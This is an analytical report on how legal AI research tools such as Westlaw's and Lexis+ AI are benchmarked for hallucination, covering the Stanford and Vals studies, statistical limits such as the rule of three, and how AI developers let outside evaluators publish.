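Ask Practical Law AI has the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions unanswered. Of its 74 complete answers, 34 were hallucinated.

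### A real case that holds the opposite

One of Westlaw's answers concerned restitution, the money a convicted fraudster must repay the victim. Courts deduct any part of the victim's property that the victim has already recovered. When a fraudster lies to get a mortgage and the bank later takes the house, the question is whether the bank has recovered part of its loan.

Westlaw's tool answered that it had, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* (2014). The case is real and deals with this subject, but the Court held the opposite. The bank lost money, and taking the house does not return any of it. The deduction comes when the bank sells the house. If the house was worth $200,000 when the bank took it but later sold for $150,000, a lawyer who trusted Westlaw's answer would deduct $200,000 instead of $150,000 and calculate a restitution figure $50,000 too low.

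The link opens a real case that no later court has overruled, so the lawyer would have to read the opinion to catch the mistake.

Lexis+ AI made similar mistakes. In one answer, it described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited *Byrd v. State* without mentioning that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that case.

Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved to find out what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A hallucination could have more than one cause. Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents but made errors in interpreting them, a problem that a better search engine would not fix.

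The team also noticed Westlaw's tool repeating rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspected that it wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against citing bad law also removed the citations a lawyer needed to spot the error.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) later described the same problem from a user's perspective. A public defender recalls asking about temporary insanity in Missouri and says the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't stand for the principle claimed. This is one person's experience and gives no error rate, but it came from ordinary work rather than a test.

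*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker can't be used to measure any product's reliability because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

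*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should ask whether the cited authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case, rather than treat invented cases as the main problem. The Stanford graders did much of this checking. It is slow because a person has to read the source and know what has happened to it since.

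### The dispute over the Westlaw product

In the first version of the study, released in May 2024, the team tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused access to the latter. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called this a comparison of apples and oranges. It also pointed out that the team had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations against the company, although the executive had been talking about AI-Assisted Research, which the team had not tested.

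That criticism was fair. A tool limited to how-to guides will struggle with questions about particular cases, and Thomson Reuters said in *AI on Trial* that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its material. But the company had itself kept the team from making the better comparison. Thomson Reuters says it gave the team access in the days before publication, after receiving an advance copy from the team, but the team says access came after the first release.

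The best-known example in the argument was the question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" She did not dissent in that case, which established the right to same-sex marriage, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the question to the Westlaw tool and got a correct answer. His test was a good reason to include the Westlaw tool in the study, but it did not affect the scores, because the team had tried the question before building the benchmark and did not count it in the results.

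In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis advertised the finding that its product was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. But its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that a better version had come out in late April, after the test. The *Byrd* answer would count as "hallucination-free" as Pfeifer defined the term, because he said it applied to linked citations, meaning references that a user can click on and read.

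The team ran its questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May 2024. Thomson Reuters was partly right, because the Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

#### Were the questions to blame?

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests had shown about 90% accuracy. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team had included types of questions that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask.

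The team's counts allow a rough check of that explanation. The table gives the number of hallucinated answers for each type.

| Type of question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 16 (20%) | 27 (34%) | 34 (43%) |
| Dependent on place or date (70) | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) | 34 (49%) |
| False premise (22) | 4 (18%) | 5 (23%) | 2 (9%) |
| Simple fact (30) | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | 17 (57%) |

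Questions with false premises and questions about who wrote an opinion are the most likely to be rare in practice. Excluding both raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. Some of its worst results were on the 20 plain questions about settled rules, like the one on fair use. It hallucinated on nine of them, compared with one for GPT-4 and none for Lexis+ AI. Dahn didn't list the types he had in mind, so he may have meant others, but false premises and authorship questions, the obvious candidates, do not explain the gap.

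Dahn's other argument is stronger. In a version of the statement that Artificial Lawyer published, he said that inaccuracies often appear beside the right answer, while a hallucination rate suggests that the whole answer is wrong. Under the Stanford rules, one false sentence was enough for a long and otherwise correct answer to count as a hallucination. The 33% therefore isn't the share of questions on which Westlaw's tool reached the wrong conclusion, and the study does not report that share.

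Such a rule penalizes long answers most. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which the team offered as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, Lexis+ AI answers as long as Westlaw's would have been hallucinated about 31% of the time instead of 21%, counting only complete answers. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length might explain a little under half of the difference.

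Dahn added that lawyers can usually catch inaccuracies quickly using the references and KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a case is still good law. KeyCite would help with an overruled case but would not have caught the mistake about *Robers*.

### Questions that rest on a mistake

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and testers write false-premise questions to measure this. The Stanford study used 22. Ten asked for a case supporting the opposite of what a court had decided, for example that people who represent themselves in Colorado can recover attorney's fees. Ten asked for support for something absurd, such as charging a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel. Two asked about the career of the fictional Judge Wilgarten.

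The tools did better than the team had feared. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool each answered 16 of the 22 questions accurately, a higher share than on any other type of question. GPT-4 answered 20 accurately. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both questions about the judge but on none of the absurd ones.

The graders were right to be lenient here and accept "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, because a lawyer who reads it will at least not cite a case that does not exist. They did not accept a bare refusal, which is why Ask Practical Law AI got credit for only one of the 22.

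These results don't show that false premises are harmless. Lexis+ AI's 18% hallucination rate comes from only 22 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 39%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) later tested eight systems that researchers had assembled from standard search methods and language models. In a set of 142 questions that legal experts wrote by hand, those with false premises did produce high hallucination rates.

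The two studies used different laws, systems and questions, so they do not contradict each other. The results may depend heavily on how plausible the false premise is. A model can easily recognise stolen sunlight as nonsense, but a slightly wrong filing deadline looks like any other deadline. A buyer would learn most by testing systems with false premises that resemble the mistakes its own lawyers and clients make.

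### What outsiders have tested since

Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of the general research assistants from Westlaw and LexisNexis since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* still relied on the Stanford results in April 2026, but warned that May 2024 "may be light-years ago" in AI. *Commit or Abstain?* cites the same 17% to 33% range in October 2026. According to the review *From Process to Evidence* (2026), such evaluations appear slowly while the field changes fast. The review also found that the existing studies measure different tasks, so they can't be combined into a trend.

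#### Surveys of state law

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a retest, but it covers a narrower function, comparing the law of all 50 states. Westlaw and LexisNexis both sell tools for this, and LexisNexis says its version does in minutes what used to take weeks. The study tested both tools with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The correct answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. The Stanford team also tested STARA, a research tool that some of its members had helped to build.

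| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw's found nearly all the laws but also reported many that did not exist. It repeatedly mistook statutes on deducting child support from benefits for statutes on deducting food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI was more often right when it reported a law, but it missed seven in ten of those that existed.

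Results also depended on how the team asked its questions. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background from their questions. Customers face the same limit, which makes this a fair test of the product but not of the model inside it. Lexis+ AI can survey every state at once or up to three at a time. When the team asked 24 questions both ways, half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% with all states at once to 83% with the smaller groups.

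#### Systems built in the laboratory

Researchers who can't access commercial products can build similar systems. Das and colleagues combined two search methods with four language models and asked 317 questions about EU data protection law and a civil code in French. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

The search method affected hallucination rates as much as many people would expect the choice of model to. On data protection law, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20% of its answers with a keyword search and in 36% with a search based on meaning. A vendor that advertises its product's model but not its search method is therefore leaving out important information.

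The study also shows that a hallucination rate depends heavily on what testers count. GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 20% of its answers, but only about 1.5% of its individual claims were hallucinated. Its answers contained 18 claims on average, so each had many chances to include a wrong one. A vendor could advertise the 1.5% and a critic could quote the 20% for the same set of answers.

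#### Tests in Australia and Singapore

The Australian law firm Allens (2025) put 30 questions to seven general-purpose models, and 23 of its senior lawyers marked the answers for substance, citations and clarity. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 all beat the best score from the year before. The firm sells none of these models, and it had more experienced graders than most academic teams could recruit. It did not test specialist legal products.

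In Singapore, the testing company Resaro tested LawNet AI, the Singapore Academy of Law's research assistant, as part of a government-led programme. Its account, *Grounding Legal Research*, lists the risks Resaro looked for, including invented answers and answers that omit an important legal qualification. Testing within a public scheme is one way to avoid the access problem that delayed the Stanford team.

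LawNet AI also appears in a Singapore benchmark that included Harvey. According to an anonymous post on the forum Legally India, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, Harvey scored 7.8%, close to LawNet AI's score, and the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 39.2%. The post does not explain the questions or the marking, and the site carries a warning not to take its posts as fact, so these scores are not a sound basis for choosing a product.

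A very low score can simply reflect strict marking. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports two kinds of result for Harvey's own benchmark. In an independent run in June 2026, the best plain model met about 83% of the individual criteria. But in October, the leading system met every criterion on only about a quarter of the assignments.

### What audits get wrong

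The Stanford studies illustrate most of the ways in which an independent test can still mislead.

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unclear or changing. They said that their rates were not estimates of how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use, though many people have quoted them that way. The breakdown by question type suggests how much the mix of questions matters. Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated 3% of the time if every question had been about a simple fact, and 20% if every question had been general research. For Westlaw's tool, the range is 17% to 41%. The ranking of the two products is more trustworthy than the rates, as it was in the vendors' own tests, because Lexis+ AI had the lower rate on all four types and no mix of them would have reversed the order.

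Small samples limit how much detail an audit can provide. On a 30-question test where each answer passes or fails, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The Stanford team's 202 questions were enough to show a difference between Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI, but too few to show much about smaller categories, such as the ten questions on local court rules. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, which soon becomes impractical for a team that pastes in each question by hand and reads every cited case.

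The study's age is a more serious problem. Its results were about a year old when it appeared in a journal in 2025, and AI systems can improve a great deal in less time than that. On Harvey's benchmark, the share of assignments completed in full rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. But newer models don't necessarily make fewer errors of every kind. *Commit or Abstain?* reports research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. So neither the study's old figures nor a switch to a newer model shows whether today's Westlaw and Lexis tools are reliable.

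The answer key can be wrong too. Afane and colleagues checked 181 cases in which STARA had apparently reported a law that did not exist. In 135 of them, the law was real and the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed it. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

The team made that full correction only for its own tool. It explained that Westlaw's tool had produced 596 apparent errors of this kind, too many to check by hand, and that only five in a sample of 47 had turned out to be right. This was a reasonable use of limited time, but the published scores of 92% and 58% are based on different answer keys. Correcting the key could have raised or lowered the commercial tools' scores, since adding a missed law makes a "yes" right and a "no" wrong. But even if Westlaw's tool had answered "yes" for all 135 laws, its accuracy would have risen by only about eight points,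 to 66%.

Academics can also have a stake in the outcome. A team that compares its own tool with commercial ones has a reason to want the commercial ones to lose, even if it sells nothing. The researchers in the 2024 study had no rival product, but they set out to test marketing claims they doubted, and they graded the answers themselves. Their description of the grading does not mention hiding which product wrote each answer, a step Vals took in October 2025. Some of their rules were also strict, such as marking a case citation as incorrect if it left out the court or gave a year that was off by one. This affected only ten questions, and excluding them changes Westlaw's rate by less than a point.

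Publishing the material lets readers find problems like these themselves. The Stanford team released a random half of its questions, answers and marks, so anyone who thinks the graders were too harsh on Westlaw can re-mark those answers. Thomson Reuters gave readers no comparable way to check its 90% figure.

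## When a benchmark can stand in for an audit

A benchmark can stand in for an audit when the parts of the test a seller controls could not have changed the answer to the buyer's question. The same test can therefore be good evidence for one claim but not for another. For example, Vectara's choice of articles matters more to a buyer who wants to know how often models hallucinate than to one choosing between two models Vectara does not sell.

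### Four kinds of test compared

The table uses CoCoBench as the example of a vendor's own test. The VLAIR column describes the October 2025 study because the February study relied on an LLM judge.

| | Vectara leaderboard | VLAIR | CoCoBench | Stanford study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the products | Vectara | Vendors volunteer | Thomson Reuters | The researchers, if they can get access |
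| Who picks the tasks | Vectara | Law firms, with Vals | Thomson Reuters | The researchers |
| Who grades | Vectara's HHEM | Lawyers and librarians chosen by Vals | An automated grader, with lawyers reviewing some answers | The researchers |
| Adversarial questions | None | None intended | None among the published examples | 22 of 202 |
| Who can stop publication | Vectara | Each vendor, for its own product | Thomson Reuters | The researchers |
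| Can outsiders repeat it | No, the articles are secret | Only on sample questions | No, the tasks are private | Partly, on the half of the questions that is public |

The October VLAIR comes close to an audit, except that vendors could withdraw. Vals issued an open call, invited the most widely used research vendors, and required only that customers already used the product for US legal research. The graders marked blind. If a vendor stayed in, a buyer can trust its score only slightly less than one from an outside audit, because a vendor with an unlucky result might have withdrawn.

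Nobody can fully repeat any of the four tests. The Stanford questions are public, but anyone who reran them now would be testing newer versions of the Westlaw and Lexis products, so a different result would not show that the original marks were wrong. Outsiders can still re-mark the old answers, which is a more useful check on the graders.

### Why the Stanford and Vals percentages cannot be subtracted

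The Stanford team found that Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of questions, and Vals gave three legal products an average accuracy of 80%. These figures don't show that legal AI's error rate fell by 13 points, from 33% to 20%, because no product appears in both studies, the answers date from spring 2024 and July 2025, and the Stanford questions were harder by design.

Subtracting the Stanford score from the Vals score, or the reverse, would be invalid even if both groups had tested the same product with the same questions on the same day, because they graded answers differently. The Stanford graders gave each answer a single label, while the Vals graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy and marked its sources separately. The next table applies both sets of published rules to invented answers.

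| Answer | Stanford label | Vals accuracy mark |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion and good sources, but one small false statement | Hallucinated | 2 out of 3 |
| Right as far as it goes, with good sources, but omits an important exception | Accurate | 2 out of 3 at most |
| Right, but cites a real case that does not support it | Hallucinated | 3 out of 3 |
| Right, with no citation | Incomplete | 3 out of 3 |
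| No answer | Incomplete | 0 out of 3 |

A product that always answered as in the first row would have a hallucination rate of 100% and a Vals accuracy of 67%, while one that always answered as in the second row could have the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of zero. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires the individual answers.

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies treated omissions. Magesh and colleagues counted a partly complete answer as correct if everything in it was true, whereas Vals deducted marks for what was missing. The lawyers scored only 18% on a Vals question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations. They gave the statutory definition and cited one court ruling, but the ruling was a weak authority and they did not explain the exceptions. The rules Magesh and colleagues used would not have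 penalised the missing exceptions, though they might have penalised the citation.

Researchers could link the two scales by scoring the same answers on both. The Stanford team has published its answers to about 100 questions per product, so another team could apply the Vals rubric to those. The result would show how the 2024 products would have scored with Vals's graders, though only on Stanford's questions.

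### "This model summarises more faithfully than that one"

A tester can support this claim by giving both models the same articles and instructions, and using a grader that is equally accurate for both. Vectara does the first part well, and its set of articles is large enough that chance is a minor problem. If two models have hallucination rates of 5% and 6% on 7,731 articles, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 0.7 percentage points.

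Errors by the grader, HHEM, are a bigger worry. If HHEM wrongly flags one more sound summary in every hundred for the second model than for the first, that alone would produce the one-point gap. The ten-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (13.6%) would require a much larger imbalance. Vectara's leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Flash-Lite is more faithful than Gemini 3 Pro on Vectara's articles, but poor evidence for ranking models a point apart.

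When two models score one point apart, human readers couldn't easily determine which is better. They would need to read about 4,000 summaries from each model to measure the gap to within a point either way. A buyer should treat such models as tied and choose on price or speed.

A buyer with unusual documents can run a much smaller test. Suppose a hospital has two models each summarise the same 200 of its records, and asks clinicians to check the summaries without telling them which model wrote each one. If the true error rates are 3% and 14%, the clinicians should find about six bad summaries from one model and 28 from the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If the rates are 3% and 5%, they should find about six and ten, and the test would be inconclusive.

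An audit would add little when Vectara's leaderboard shows a wide gap between two models from other developers. It would add more if one of the models were Vectara's own, because Vectara could have tuned that model to its grader.

### "This tool is accurate enough for a lawyer who checks it"

This claim is about a lawyer working with a tool, which neither Vals nor the Stanford team tested. Vals's lawyers worked without generative AI, and the Stanford team graded answers that no lawyer had checked.

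The share of a tool's answers that are wrong and get past a lawyer is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the lawyer misses. If 10% of answers are wrong and the lawyer misses one in five of those, 2% of all answers will be wrong and get past the lawyer. A tool with a 5% error rate would do worse if its mistakes were so subtle that the lawyer missed half of them, since 2.5% would get through.

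Existing tests measure the first number better than the second. Examples from Magesh and colleagues at Stanford suggest that the second could be high, because several errors involved real cases that a lawyer would have to read. They also note that long answers take longer to check, since the lawyer has to verify each statement and citation. This counts against Westlaw's tool, which gave the longest answers.

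Checking also has to take less time than doing the research. The lawyers in the October study took about 23 minutes per question. Suppose a lawyer spends *c* minutes checking each AI answer, rejects a share *p* of them and researches those questions from scratch. The tool saves time if

c + 23 × p < 23

Checking must take less than about 18 minutes if the lawyer rejects one answer in five, or about 15 minutes if the lawyer rejects one in three. A product that answers in seconds can still waste a lawyer's time if its citations are hard to verify.

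The best evidence would come from an experiment in which lawyers were randomly assigned to answer some questions with the tool and others without it. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which ones were written with the tool, and the testers would record how long each answer took. The testers could also insert known errors into some of the tool's answers and count how many the lawyers caught. A vendor could pay for such an experiment without ruining it, provided it couldn't choose the questions or withhold the result.

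What counts as enough depends on the job. A lawyer who wants a first idea of whether a rule applies can tolerate more errors than one who is about to file a brief. The VLAIR results reasonably support using the tested products for a first answer to a routine question. They don't establish how safe the final work is after a busy lawyer has looked it over.

### "This tool does not hallucinate"

A single hallucination refutes the claim that a tool never hallucinates, so the Stanford study refuted it for the versions tested in 2024. Because no number of correct answers can prove the claim, a vendor can at most show that hallucinations are rarer than some stated rate.

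A test of *n* questions with no failures rules out rates above about 3/n, which is why Pieces Technologies' claim was so hard to support. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and its derivation is short. If a tool hallucinates on a share *p* of questions, the chance that it gets through *n* independent questions without hallucinating is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

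(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Questions with no hallucination | Highest rate not ruled out | Hallucinations per 10,000 questions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A perfect score on a test the size of the VLAIR or the Stanford study would therefore allow a hallucination rate of nearly 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a vendor would need about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations. If graders found one hallucination, the vendor would need about 4,700 answers to support the same claim, and if they found two, about 6,300.

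These figures hold only if the graders catch every hallucination. If they catch only three in four, the vendor needs about 4,000 clean answers instead of 3,000. Checking 3,000 answers carefully by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take 1,000 hours.

The questions must also be a random sample of what customers ask. A tool's score on three thousand easy questions would be little evidence of its reliability if customers use it for hard ones. Ten follow-up questions in one conversation are weaker evidence than ten unrelated questions, because the tool may succeed or fail on all of them together. Sampling real questions is difficult for legal tools because the questions may contain confidential information about customers' clients. An outside auditor would need permission to read them, or would have to rely on the vendor to remove the confidential information.

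Adversarial questions can quickly show whether a tool hallucinates at all, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. A vendor that wants to be believed should pass both an adversarial test and a test on randomly chosen customer questions, then advertise something narrower than "hallucination-free" that applies only to the version tested. For example, it could say that lawyers checked a named version's answers to 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions from a given month and found no invented or misused authorities.

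### Bringing a cooperative test closer to an audit

The most valuable change to the VLAIR would be to have vendors agree to publication before anyone knows the results. A vendor could withdraw up to the end of Vals's technical check, but after that its score would appear whatever it was. The vendor could attach a reply, for instance to say that a newer version had come out. However, some vendors would refuse to enter on these terms.

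A weaker alternative is to let vendors withdraw but still publish their scores without their names. Readers could then see how much the withdrawals had improved the published average. This works only if several vendors withdraw, since readers could easily match a single anonymous score to the one vendor known to have left. Vals would also have to put the rule in its terms for future studies, because past participants joined on the understanding that they could withdraw their scores.

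Adding adversarial questions would take lawyers' time, because someone has to write a plausible mistake and work out what a good answer would say about it. A test would need about 60 of these questions to measure a failure rate of around 20% to within ten points either way, nearly three times as many as the Stanford study had. Testers should report these results separately, because an average over 60 adversarial questions and 200 ordinary ones would not show performance on either kind.

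Checking passes as well as failures would take fairly little time. Reviewers could check 200 randomly chosen passes from a study like the February VLAIR in about 17 hours, at five minutes each, compared with the 400-odd hours that Vals estimated for marking everything by hand. If they found ten mistaken passes, the estimated error rate among passes would be about 5%. If they found none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1.5%. The drawback for vendors is that corrections could then lower their scores.

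Separating funding from results is harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Law firms could pool money for legal tests, since they need the results. But firms that paid nothing could read the published scores too, so each firm has a reason to let others pay. A tester could reserve the detailed results for subscribers, but that would make the test harder for everyone else to check. Collecting a fixed fee from vendors before the test is simpler, but the tester would still want their business the next year.

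Retesting after updates means paying for much of the work again. A small retest saves money but misses small changes. With 50 new questions each time, an accuracy score could fall from 80% to 65% by chance alone. Reusing questions makes the comparison more precise, but each use gives the vendor another chance to learn them from its logs. A sensible compromise would be to repeat some questions, replace the rest, and print the product's version and test date beside every score.

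Testers could also disclose the conditions they worked under, which takes almost no effort. Several organisations that test AI models for safety have adopted the AEF-1 standard, which includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In one such disclosure, the non-profit SecureBio said it had only four business days to test an OpenAI model, although the standard says at least 20 are often necessary. A similar form for legal benchmarks could list which vendors are customers, how many lawyers took part, and who withdrew and when.

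### Would stricter terms drive vendors away?

Some vendors would probably leave, and a rigorous test of two obscure products could be less useful to buyers than a lenient test of ten popular ones. The number of participants in MITRE's security evaluations fell from 30 to 11 in three years as the test became more demanding, though the vendors that left gave other reasons. Vendors can also fairly object to being locked into a test whose quality they can't judge in advance.

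Letting vendors withdraw after seeing their results can attract more entrants, but it can also lose scores. Suppose a tester invites ten vendors. If withdrawal is allowed, eight enter and three withdraw after seeing poor results. If it isn't, only five enter, and all five scores appear. Buyers get five scores either way, but under the stricter terms they know that nobody removed a score after seeing it. The five might still not be typical of the market, because confident vendors would be more likely to enter.

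The October VLAIR is some evidence that lenient terms do little to get more vendors' scores published. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis stayed out even though they could have withdrawn at any time before publication, and vLex joined but withdrew. Stricter terms could not have lost the study those three scores, though they might have lost it some of the four it obtained.

Buyers can give vendors a reason to take part in benchmarks. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, and *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that manufacturers actively take part although testing is voluntary. Car makers have less to gain from refusing, because a tester can buy a car from a dealer. Legal research products come with contracts, so the pressure would have to come from customers. Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss helped write questions for the October study. If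 large firms like these asked for a current score before renewing a contract, staying out would hurt a vendor more than a mediocre result.

### What AI developers let their auditors publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for outside evaluators working inside the companies. The evaluators study safety rather than legal accuracy, but the terms are an example of an arrangement between a full veto and no control.

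As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

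METR published two reports on 5 November under terms that allowed redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent METR from publishing a disagreement.

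According to the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

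On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have described terms that differ in detail.

- Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
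- Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version. These terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

A legal benchmark could fairly easily adopt the useful part of these arrangements. A vendor may have a good reason to hide how its search system works, but its score on law firms' questions reveals very little about the system. Vals could publish every score and still let vendors redact technical secrets.

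### Reading one advertised score

Alexi, which scored 80% on accuracy in the October VLAIR, promoted its performance as independently validated. A law firm considering Alexi's research product could read that score as follows.

The score comes from 199 questions about US law, most of them the kind that large private firms ask, each with a hint about where to search. Alexi answered them in July 2025, so the score describes a product that is now well over a year old. The blind marking and unseen questions are good reasons to believe the score is genuine. The choice of questions could have moved it by about five points either way. The three legal products all scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, so the firm shouldn't choose among them on that measure.

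The 80% includes partial marks, so anywhere from none to about 40 of the answers could have been wrong or missing. The firm should ask Alexi or Vals how many answers got zero, how many cited an authority that didn't exist or didn't support the point, and whether anyone has tested the current version.

Whatever the reply, the firm can take 60 research questions that its lawyers have recently answered and run them through the current product. If a lawyer checks the results and finds six wrong answers, the error rate on the firm's own work is probably between 5% and 20%. If checking takes ten minutes per answer, and the firm's lawyers need 23 minutes to research a question themselves, the average question would take between 11 and 15 minutes with the tool, including the time to redo wrong answers. The firm would save time even at 15 minutes, as long as its lawyers caught the wrong answers.
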